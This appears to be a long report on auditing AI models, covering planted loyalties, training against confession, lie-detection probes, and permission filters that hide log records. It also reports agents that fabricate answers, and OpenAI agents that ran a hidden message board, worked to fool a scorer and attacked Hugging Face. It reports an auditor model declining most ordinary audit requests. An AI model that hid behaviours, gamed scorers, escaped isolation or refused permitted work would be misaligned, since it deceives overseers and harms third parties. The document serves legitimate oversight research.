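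An auditor could instead test every plausible combination of politician and trigger. With 200 possible people and 50 possible triggers, that would be 10,000 combinations, or 200,000 conversations at 20 per combination. Lamerton and Roger conclude that practical audits would have to start with the most likely suspects. They had more success with an AI monitor that read samples of the training data, which an auditor with only API access cannot see.

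At level 5, when Petri was given the whole secret, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest untrained model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the version that had one. The untrained model's results were false alarms, and it may just have been poor at refusing extreme requests.

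With only 20 conversations per model, the untrained model could have scored higher by chance. Taken at face value, though, the scores imply that a clean conversation makes the loyalty more likely to be present. With a detection probability of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.7, the formula for null results raises the probability of the loyalty from a prior of 10% to 18%.

To distinguish loyalty from general compliance, the researchers repeated the level 5 tests on the middle-sized model with other politicians' names. The five black-box techniques produced apparent loyalty to the real target in 18% of completions, and to each of four other politicians in 4% to 8%. This comparison is much more informative than the 18% alone, but an auditor can't make it without knowing the right name.

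### What planted behaviours reveal about ordinary models

A model with a planted behaviour is a positive control like those Kaur recommends. Experiments with such models can therefore help estimate the detection probability and, if they also include clean models, the false-alarm rate. They cannot provide the prior, because they don't measure how common such behaviours are in models on the market. Lamerton and Roger, for example, showed that a model with a secret loyalty can pass these tests, but not how many models on the market have one.

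Even the detection probability may not carry over to an ordinary model, because it depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. *AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. An AI investigator with its best black-box tool identified the behaviour in more than 80% of its attempts on the models taught from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tool gave a much smaller advantage on the models taught from conversations. Similarly, across the original auditing game and its replication, the third-person technique worked on one model and failed on another with the same aim. The detection probability might differ again for behaviour that develops by accident during ordinary training.

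It is unclear whether concealment that a model develops by itself would be easier or harder to find than concealment it was trained to use. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model trained directly to hide its abilities may be harder to catch, because it doesn't need to write out a plan that auditors could read. But a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own might adapt when auditors try to draw them out. Lamerton and Roger also acknowledge that the loyalty they planted was unusually narrow, and few auditors would expect to find it by general questioning.

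Auditors do better when the behaviour is more open. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This offers some reassurance about open sabotage, but it does not show how likely the audit is to catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

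Many of these games also give the auditor a hint that real audits lack. The investigator in *AuditBench* is told that its target has a planted behaviour, cannot report that it found nothing, and succeeds if any one of ten guesses is right. Its success rate therefore does not show how often it would raise a false alarm about a clean model or give up too early on a bad one.

Ordinary testing can miss a behaviour even when nobody planted it or tried to hide it. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to bring out more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour, and they note that such patterns often appear only after a model is in wide use. Kane and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 3, which expresses what looks like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges with a user, so an auditor who sent single questions would miss it. These behaviours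 are odd habits rather than secret aims, so they do not show that ordinary models have hidden loyalties.

One habit that Chowdhury and colleagues found is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Kane and colleagues' own test prompts showed no sign of this, so an auditor who used only those prompts would have reported a null result. The large automated search found prompts that triggered it, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Those null results deserve more weight than the ones from the test prompts, because the search had already found a hidden behaviour in the same model. Kane and colleagues also got a matching result with a method that required access to the weights. When they trained a small fraction of the adjustable parameters on examples of each behaviour, the model readily took up the false claims about code but not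 the anger or the drug advice.

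## When deeper access helps an audit and when it does not

Auditors who see only a model's answers can miss a secret loyalty, but not every auditor needs the model's weights. For some questions the weights add almost nothing, and for others an auditor who has them can still get a falsely reassuring result.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five weaknesses of black-box audits. In February 2024 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company does such audits, replied on the blog mathbabe with *Black box auditing is fine*. O'Neil calls all five points wrong, but three of her replies in effect accept the point and argue that it doesn't matter.

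Auditors cannot try every possible input and have to rely on rules of thumb, so ordinary test sets miss jailbreaks and backdoors. O'Neil answers that real audits don't use invented inputs. O'Neil's company collects all the historical data it can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. O'Neil adds that a general understanding of an algorithm is not a realistic goal, since even its programmers don't have one.

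Casper and colleagues also object that black-box auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. For similar reasons, black-box tests give little help with repairs. O'Neil accepts both points but says neither task is the auditor's job. An auditor decides whether something is going wrong, such as a health company's algorithm treating Black patients badly, and engineers find out where and why. An auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest, and might look only for problems that are easy to fix.

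Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods for explaining decisions are unreliable, and that the reasons language models output often do not match how they produced their answers. O'Neil agrees, but thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to pass them without fixing the flaw. O'Neil would not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passed a good set of tests.

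### Measuring outcomes and ruling out hidden behaviour

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different audits in mind. O'Neil wants to know how a system has treated people, which an auditor with complete records of its decisions can find out without knowing how the system works. Casper and colleagues want to rule out failures that may not have happened yet. For example, a loan model with the kind of cryptographic backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described could have a clean record until someone used the key.

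O'Neil's audits are also not purely black-box as Casper and colleagues define the term, because they use records of past decisions. Those records show how a company has used its system, so access to them counts as outside-the-box. In the build-tool example, O'Neil's method would mean asking for the tool's logs instead of sending more tasks through the API, and the two sides would probably agree on that case.

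Auditors with and without access to a model's weights differ more in how they can rule out hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. An auditor with the weights can, for example, calculate which changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, while a black-box auditor has to guess. Some of the most effective attacks on commercial models came from researchers who did this calculation on an openly available model and then tried the resulting inputs on the commercial one.

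The weights also let auditors look for the information a behaviour would require. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Queries can only produce conversations in which it did or didn't. But the auditor could also train a classifier on the model's activations to detect whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, Casper and colleagues say, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. The auditor would still need a positive control for this null result, because the model might hold the information in a form the classifier misses.

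In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and ask when auditors need more. They see one advantage of black-box audits as being that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, argue that auditors should stop assuming this. They compare AI companies with the carmaker in the "Dieselgate" scandal, whose cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. They also describe research showing that a company can give an auditor a sample that passes a fairness test and looks just like an honest one, even to an auditor who knows the true distribution. This is a problem for O'Neil's method when the audited company supplies the data.

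Le Merrer and Tredan do not think white-box access solves the problem. Auditors have to tailor white-box methods to each model, while black-box methods work on any model. The company could also falsify any information it gives the auditor. Le Merrer and Tredan recommend that auditors rely on as little of this information as possible and have legal powers to check what they do use, for example by inspecting data on the company's servers.

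### What access is worth for three audit questions

Developers resist giving auditors deeper access because of secrecy and security concerns, so it matters whether auditors can make up for less access with something else. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three audit questions.

They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. A probe receives whatever the auditor could see and produces a verdict. The researchers varied three resources:

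- **Access** began with the model's final output, then added the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. They added the layers nearest the output first.
- **Data** was the number of queries.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe.

They trained probes for every combination of the three, with 64 runs each, and scored them on cases outside the training data. They then drew maps whose contour lines join combinations that perform equally well. The maps show how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another, such as how many extra queries make up for a missing layer. They use the best of the 64 runs, which slightly overstates how well the probes perform, but a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

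One question was how differently a model treats two groups, measured by the fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for each group. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs, one of which recorded a person's group. They rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that it varied widely across the finished models. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the model's answers and estimated the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

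Access mattered little because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone, given enough of them. If a model approves about half of each group, an auditor who compares 50 people from each can measure the gap only to within about 20 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, the margin shrinks to about two points, so a finding of no gap is much stronger evidence, even though the access is the same.

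The results were very different when Goyal and colleagues tested whether a developer was reporting the model's real answers. Suppose a bank's model would refuse a loan application. When an auditor asks about it, the bank runs a similar application that the model accepts and reports that answer instead. They simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe then had to tell the substituted answers from the honest ones.

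Success was measured by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. When the probe saw only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or whether it had one query per model or 1,400. A "yes" to the wrong application looks the same as a "yes" to the right one. To detect the substitution, the probe would have had to learn to predict the model's answers. An auditor who finds no substitution in such answers therefore has no evidence about whether any occurred.

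Deeper access helped here. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. These gains brought the average to only about 0.7, though probes with more queries did better. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it keeps details of the application that later layers lose.

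The simulated bank replaced the application with another one but passed on the model's internal values for the replacement unaltered. A bank could try to falsify those values too, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder. An auditor with a copy of the model could avoid the problem by running the original application through it, as long as the copy was the version the bank used.

The third question was whether a language model was lying. The researchers used existing transcripts from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had been told either to be truthful or to deceive when judging whether statements were true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

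Without hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the average AUROC from about 0.73 to 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Adding a single layer to 100 transcripts therefore raised AUROC slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

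The averages hide large differences between models, so an access rule that suits one model may be wrong for another. With only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access could improve the score much more on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for the missing layers.

The comparison may also understate what a black-box auditor can do. The probe received the text only as a compressed count of word pieces, without their order. A capable language model that read the replies and knew which statements were true might detect many more of the lies.

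### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other kinds of lies. In one set, models denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, models under similar pressure gave a different answer than they did in neutral conditions. In the last, models claimed the opposite of their established self-descriptions.

With full access and the most data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When models changed their answers under pressure, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Probes did best on these changed answers with only the word probabilities, and adding the hidden layers made them worse. Extra training transcripts usually made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new lies. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned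 to recognise models that had been told to lie, which would not help when a model lies for another reason.

White-box audits can therefore produce false reassurance too. Suppose one reply in ten is a lie, and an auditor sets a detector to flag 5% of honest replies. If the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 95% of the lies, and an unflagged reply has a 0.6% chance of being a lie. With an AUROC of 0.67, it catches about 15% of the lies, and an unflagged reply has a 9% chance of being a lie, barely below the original 10%. An auditor who had validated the detector on familiar lies would assume the risk was 0.6% when it was actually 9%.

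Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers, so the exact trade-offs between access, data and compute will not carry over to frontier models. The experiments also did not cover access to weights or training data. The researchers suggest that audit rules should specify access, data and compute together, and that an auditor who cannot get one of these could bargain for more of another. This would work for a fairness gap but not for substituted answers, where a million extra yes-or-no answers would not make up for the lost access.

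### Flaws that queries can find

Queries can be enough even when the auditor does not know what is wrong with a model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial. Some predicted death within six months, and others predicted death or dependency on other people's care. The researchers made three copies of each model, planted one flaw in each copy, and mixed the copies with the originals. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or contained an arbitrary jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

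The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which did not know which models had planted flaws. It could only invent patients, submit them and see the predictions. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, this amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws, and the researchers estimated the true success rate at between 80% and 99%. A simple script found all 24, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for.

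Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, while 15% of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, so people would have to check its reports before acting on them.

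An empty report from Astra would still have been fairly reassuring. Astra returned empty reports in 3 of 24 audits of clean models and in at most 3 of 72 audits of faulty ones. By the formula for null results, an empty report would lower the probability that a model is faulty from 10% to below 4%, though this estimate is based on small numbers.

The task suited a black-box auditor because the models had only 25 inputs, the flaws were large and followed simple patterns, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A systematic search of invented patients would find most such flaws, but a search for the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted would fail without the right politician's name. Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two clean neural networks, which hardly improved the accuracy of its descriptions of them.

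An earlier experiment by the same researchers separated access to weights from the ability to calculate with them. For *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang trained networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. When Astra could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, including 12 in which it had only the network's predictions. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted.

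When Astra had the weights as text but could not run calculations, it did well only on small networks. In a network with 3,457 weights, it found one of the relationships in only one of three attempts. Its basic instructions also led it to decline 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. It stopped refusing when a longer instruction told it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue. Because the refusals came from the auditor's instructions, recording them as audits that found nothing would have misrepresented the networks.

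### Evidence that auditors cannot use

The language models in *AuditBench* are harder to audit because the researchers trained them not to confess their planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI investigator chat with each model, then tested the effect of adding one more tool. With chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best results came from black-box tools that used a helper model to write many varied prompts, which raised the figure to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same tools without the helper made no difference, partly because the investigator used them badly or not at all.

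Tools that read or altered the model's activations had mixed effects. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered success by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger kind. With one tool, which adjusted the activations and was meant to make the model more honest, success fell to 22.3%. The models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

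In other cases the investigator had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool for reading activations picked out features related to competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With another model, which was biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful investigations from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15.

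Access to a model's internals may still help auditors. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now well behind the best, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. Tools that use internals helped the AI agents that played the earlier auditing game. The black-box tools that succeeded also require more access than an ordinary chat window provides.

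The hardest models to audit had been trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Investigators identified their behaviours only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. Even with no false alarms, a null result at that rate would lower a 10% suspicion that a model has a given behaviour only to about 8%.

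Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, explaining what each passage required and citing evidence. The model always had the passage, but Yoo varied the other evidence. One group of reports had extracts and notes from the passage, a second had readings from another model's activations as it processed the passage, and a third had both. A fourth group had readings that belonged to a different passage, and the auditing model was not told. Human reviewers scored the reports in these four groups from 1 to 5.

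| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with internal readings cited about ten pieces of evidence each, compared with about four for reports with extracts, but they tied their claims to the passage less well. The 60 reports with the wrong readings cited almost as much evidence as those with the right ones. Of these 60, 39 were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditing model could get the right answer by reading the passage and then add irrelevant citations.

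Reports with both kinds of evidence were the most useful, but they drew on about seven times as many items as reports with extracts alone, so the mixture may not be why. The reports with extracts alone had no internal readings to misuse, which partly explains their perfect score for avoiding misuse. Because the answers were in the passages, the experiment cannot show how much internal readings help with hidden behaviour.

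Yoo's control would be useful in other audits. If an auditor cites internal readings to support "no problem found", someone could secretly replace them with readings from a different model and ask for the report again. If the conclusion and the confidence stayed the same, the readings contributed nothing to either.

### The value of a null result at each level of access

This table applies these results, the results on hidden behaviour, and the build-tool example to particular audit questions. The outside-the-box access column assumes the records are complete and genuine.

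| Audit question | Do the outputs contain the answer? | Null result with black-box access | Null result with grey- or white-box access | Null result with outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model favour one group on average? | Yes | Strong, if the sample is large and representative | Hardly any stronger | Strong for people the system has already judged |
| Does a small prediction model have a large flaw of a known kind? | Yes | Strong | About the same | Depends on whether the flaw has affected past cases |
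| Is the developer substituting other answers for the model's own? | Not if the auditor sees only yes or no | Worthless | Moderate, and strong if the auditor can run the true model | Strong, if the records show the original answers |
| Is the model telling lies of a kind the detector has met? | Partly | Moderate, and better with more transcripts | Strong | Not tested |
| Is the model telling lies of a new kind? | Partly | Weak | Weak, and sometimes worthless | Not tested |
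| Does the model have a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger? | Only if a prompt happens to set it off | Weak | Varies with the model and with the auditor's skill | Potentially strong, if the training data reveal the behaviour |
| Does the agent switch off tests in the build tool? | No, because the API does not reach the tool | Worthless | Weak | Strong, if the auditor can search the build tool's logs |

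## Searches that return nothing because of permissions

The build tool's logs would show whether the agent switches off tests. But if the auditor's account can access only the logs of customer products, a search for them on the developer's search page will return an empty list.

### From query to report

The auditor searches for every session in which the agent switched off a test. The database first applies the permissions on the auditor's account. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, administrators can set these permissions row by row. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *Row Security Policies*, the program normally checks each row against the policy before it applies the conditions in the user's query, and it skips any row that fails. If none of the remaining rows match, the auditor gets an empty table with no sign that the database withheld records, and reports that a search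 of the logs found no switched-off tests.

Other refusals in the same program are easy to spot. In one of the manual's examples, a user named Alice asks for a whole table of accounts, including the scrambled passwords, and gets the error "permission denied". In another, an administrator who may see that table only from a local connection tries to read it over a network and gets "(0 rows)" with no error. An oversight can have the same effect, because ordinary users see no rows in a protected table if nobody has written a policy for it. In November 2025 the manual gained an account of which policy violations raise errors and which silently hide rows (Rasheed, 2025, *Improve description of RLS policies applied by command type*).

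Web servers can deliberately hide a refusal. They normally answer a request for a forbidden page with the code 403, "Forbidden", and a request for a missing page with 404, "Not Found". But *4xx Client Error*, part of the HTTP standard RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), also allows a server to send 404 for a forbidden page, to hide that it exists. A 404 can therefore mean either that the server found no page or that it is "not willing to disclose that one exists". JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* describes a setting that replaces 403 with 404 in the company's software for storing programs. There are good reasons to use it, since a file's name alone might reveal an unannounced product. But an auditor who gets a 404 can't tell whether the file is missing or forbidden.

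### The closed-world assumption

An auditor who reads an empty result as "this never happened" is relying on a rule that works well for many databases. Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) calls this rule the closed-world assumption, which treats a fact as false if it is not in the database and does not follow from what is there. For example, an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one can conclude that the flight does not go there. This is more practical than listing every route the airline doesn't fly. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open.

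Reiter stressed that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the subject. A filtered view doesn't meet this condition, even when the database behind it is complete. A record may be missing from the view because it never existed or because the account lacks permission to see it.

In a slightly extended version of one of Reiter's examples, a school has four teachers, a, b, c and d. Its database records that a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. A query for teachers who do not teach B correctly returns c and d. If an account has access to the list of teachers but not to a's classes, the same query returns a, c and d, and the false answer looks just like the true ones. Similarly, if an auditor could see the list of build sessions but not the records of switched-off tests, a query for sessions with no switched-off tests would return every session.

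### Missing records in platform data

Social media researchers have met this problem in data from the platforms. Through a research group called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics figures on how people viewed, clicked and shared links. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the US figures covered only about half of Facebook's US users, the ones whose activity made their political leanings clear. Researchers had used the data for two years. Facebook had left out the other users by mistake rather than by restricting permissions, but a search of the data would miss them in either case.

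Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University found the gap when he compared the data with Facebook's own report on its most widely viewed content and the two did not match (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*, 2021).

In an addendum to their paper *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) revisit a discrepancy they had found before Facebook corrected its data. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's data for December 2018, but 7% in independent data from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, restricted to links that appeared in Facebook's dataset. The original paper left open whether a factor such as differences between mobile and desktop use explained the gap. When Facebook supplied the missing users, its figure also fell to 7%.

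Facebook's dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares, and fake news is more likely to be shared publicly. Without the restriction to those links, the Nielsen figure was only 2.5%. The 100-share threshold distorted the results more than the missing users did, but the researchers knew about it and could measure its effect.

TikTok's research API lets approved researchers look up videos. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, tried to look up about 260,000 videos from volunteers' viewing histories. The API returned nothing for 70,239 of them, and its error codes did not explain why. The researchers therefore used a program to check the same videos on TikTok's public site, a practice called scraping. About 36% of the missing videos were no longer public.

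Some of the other failures came from how the researchers requested the videos. They asked for 100 at a time, and if a batch included removed videos, the API could omit public ones too. The researchers recovered about 12,400 videos by requesting them in new batches or individually. That left roughly one in eight of the original 260,000 videos public but missing from the API, although the researchers had not yet retried all of these individually. Some came from creators in Canada, whom the API excludes according to TikTok's documentation, and others were advertisements. Many were missing for no known reason. One missing video, with more than 30 million views, showed TikTok's chief executive responding to a proposed US ban.

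Entrena-Serrano and colleagues noticed the gap because they began with a list of videos that existed. They point out that researchers who search by hashtag, for example, have no such list, so they have no real way to know whether their results are accurate.

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used accounts they controlled to record more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended around two elections, then looked for the same posts through the research APIs. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Instagram's owner, Meta, for a time gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recorded Instagram posts came from smaller accounts. Meta later lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers and then to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of those posts.

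Political posts were more likely to be missing than others. When Bekavac and Mayer last checked the TikTok posts, 54% of the political ones were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. Platforms also remove posts for breaking their rules, so an auditor who searched for election manipulation would probably have a lower chance of seeing it than the overall coverage suggests.

### How AI agents report empty results

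An AI agent that audits logs gets its results through the same kind of interface. Most evidence on how agents treat empty results comes from searches that failed for reasons other than permissions.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer from commercial databases. Some searches came back empty because the model and the database used different words. One database listed 28,417 people under "vp" and none under "vice_president". Of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, 41% told the user, falsely, that no such records existed, and 28% did so without any hedge. Another 12% invented a figure. Agents tried a different search term in 11 runs but never found the right one. They did not claim absence when the database returned real data, so the empty results probably caused the false claims. The researchers are affiliated with the company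 that connected the models to the databases, though the findings reflect badly mainly on the databases.

Agents do much better when a failure is obvious. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases after a tool failed, depending on their instructions. When the result stated that the tool had failed, they said so honestly. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) saw a similar pattern with biology databases. Their agent generally disclosed authorisation failures but often didn't mention silent ones, such as a list of results cut short by the software. This is the most direct evidence on permissions, though only a side observation without figures. It suggests that an AI auditor would usually report a 403 but might well treat a disguised 404 as a finding.

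A warning may not stop an agent from reporting a wrong result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested seven models on databases with hidden faults, such as ignoring one of the search conditions. The agents reported a wrong count in 74% of runs. When an automatic check warned them that the result was wrong, the rate was still 70%. Telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the software that ran the searches withheld any count that failed the check, the agents gave a wrong answer in 1.7% of runs.

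An AI auditor should therefore at least be allowed to report that it could not determine something. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to stop, uses a suitable standard for failed tools. The agent should report the failure and may label the parts of its output that it could not verify. None of these experiments gave an agent a filtered account and asked it to audit a company's logs, so how often AI auditors would make this mistake is unknown.

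### Checking an empty result

Suppose the developer's agent ran 500,000 sessions in a month, and the company keeps the session logs in four stores. The auditor searches all four for switched-off tests. The search page merges the results into one list, which is empty.

| Log store | Sessions | Sessions with a switched-off test | What happened to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 250,000 | 0 | Finished |
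| Coding product | 90,000 | 0 | Finished |
| Spreadsheet product | 60,000 | 0 | Timed out |
| Build tool | 100,000 | 300 | Permission filter removed every record |

An auditor who took this for a complete search would find the result very reassuring. With a 10% prior probability of tampering, a 90% chance that a complete search would find it, and no false alarms, the formula for null results gives a 1.1% chance that tampering occurred.

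The auditor has the search page record whether each search finished, failed or was refused. The record shows that the search of the spreadsheet store timed out, and a repeat search there finishes with no matches. The build tool still appears to have been searched successfully, because its database raises no error when it filters out rows. Switching off PostgreSQL's "row_security" setting leaves the filter in place but makes any query that would lose rows to it fail with an error. PostgreSQL's manual suggests doing this for backups, where silently missing rows "could be disastrous", and an auditor could ask for it too.

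**Comparing totals with an independent count can reveal hidden records.** Li and colleagues suggest repeating an empty search without its conditions. Here that returns 400,000 sessions, so nothing looks wrong. The check that Dip and colleagues used for counts, which adds the sessions that match a condition to those that don't and compares the sum with the total, would also pass because 0 + 400,000 = 400,000. The permission filter removes the same records from all three counts, so the auditor needs a total from a source the filter doesn't affect. The finance department's usage records list 500,000 sessions. A similar comparison by Giglietto exposed Facebook's gap. The difference might still have a cause other than hidden records, for example if finance counts restarted sessions twice.

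**The auditor can search for records known to exist.** Finance's list gives each session an identifier, so the auditor picks 30 sessions at random and looks them up. With a fifth of all sessions hidden, about six should be missing, and the chance that all 30 appear is only about 0.1%. With five lookups, the chance that all of them appear would be 33%. The missing sessions all turn out to be from the build tool. The auditor could also ask an engineer to deliberately disable a test in the build tool, then search for that event, which would check the query as well as the permissions. Doing this in the coding product would not show whether the build tool's records are visible. Access can change, so a long audit needs repeated lookups. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, for example, set up a public dashboard that checks every day whether TikTok's API returns ten known videos.

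The auditor now knows that the search covered 80% of sessions, but the chance that any tampering would appear in those sessions may be lower, because an agent might behave differently in a tool that no customer uses. If the auditor thinks any tampering is as likely to be confined to the build tool as to show up in the customer logs, v is 0.5 and the detection probability is 0.45. The remaining chance of tampering is then 5.8%, about five times the figure from the first reading.

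An auditor can check an empty result by having someone with wider permissions repeat the query. For example, an engineer might run the original search while the auditor watches, and get 300 matches. If the developer considers the build logs too sensitive to share, the engineer could show the auditor only the number. An account with wider permissions can also miss records. The administrator in PostgreSQL's example had permission to see every row and still saw none, because of the type of connection. An auditor who receives a set of records instead of an account, such as the transcripts that OpenAI supplied to METR and the research group Redwood Research, has no query to repeat.

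## Investigating from records the developer supplied

METR and Redwood received those transcripts because OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

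Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board hidden in the system that supplied their software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so it would have accepted the flags.

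Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

### What the investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour.

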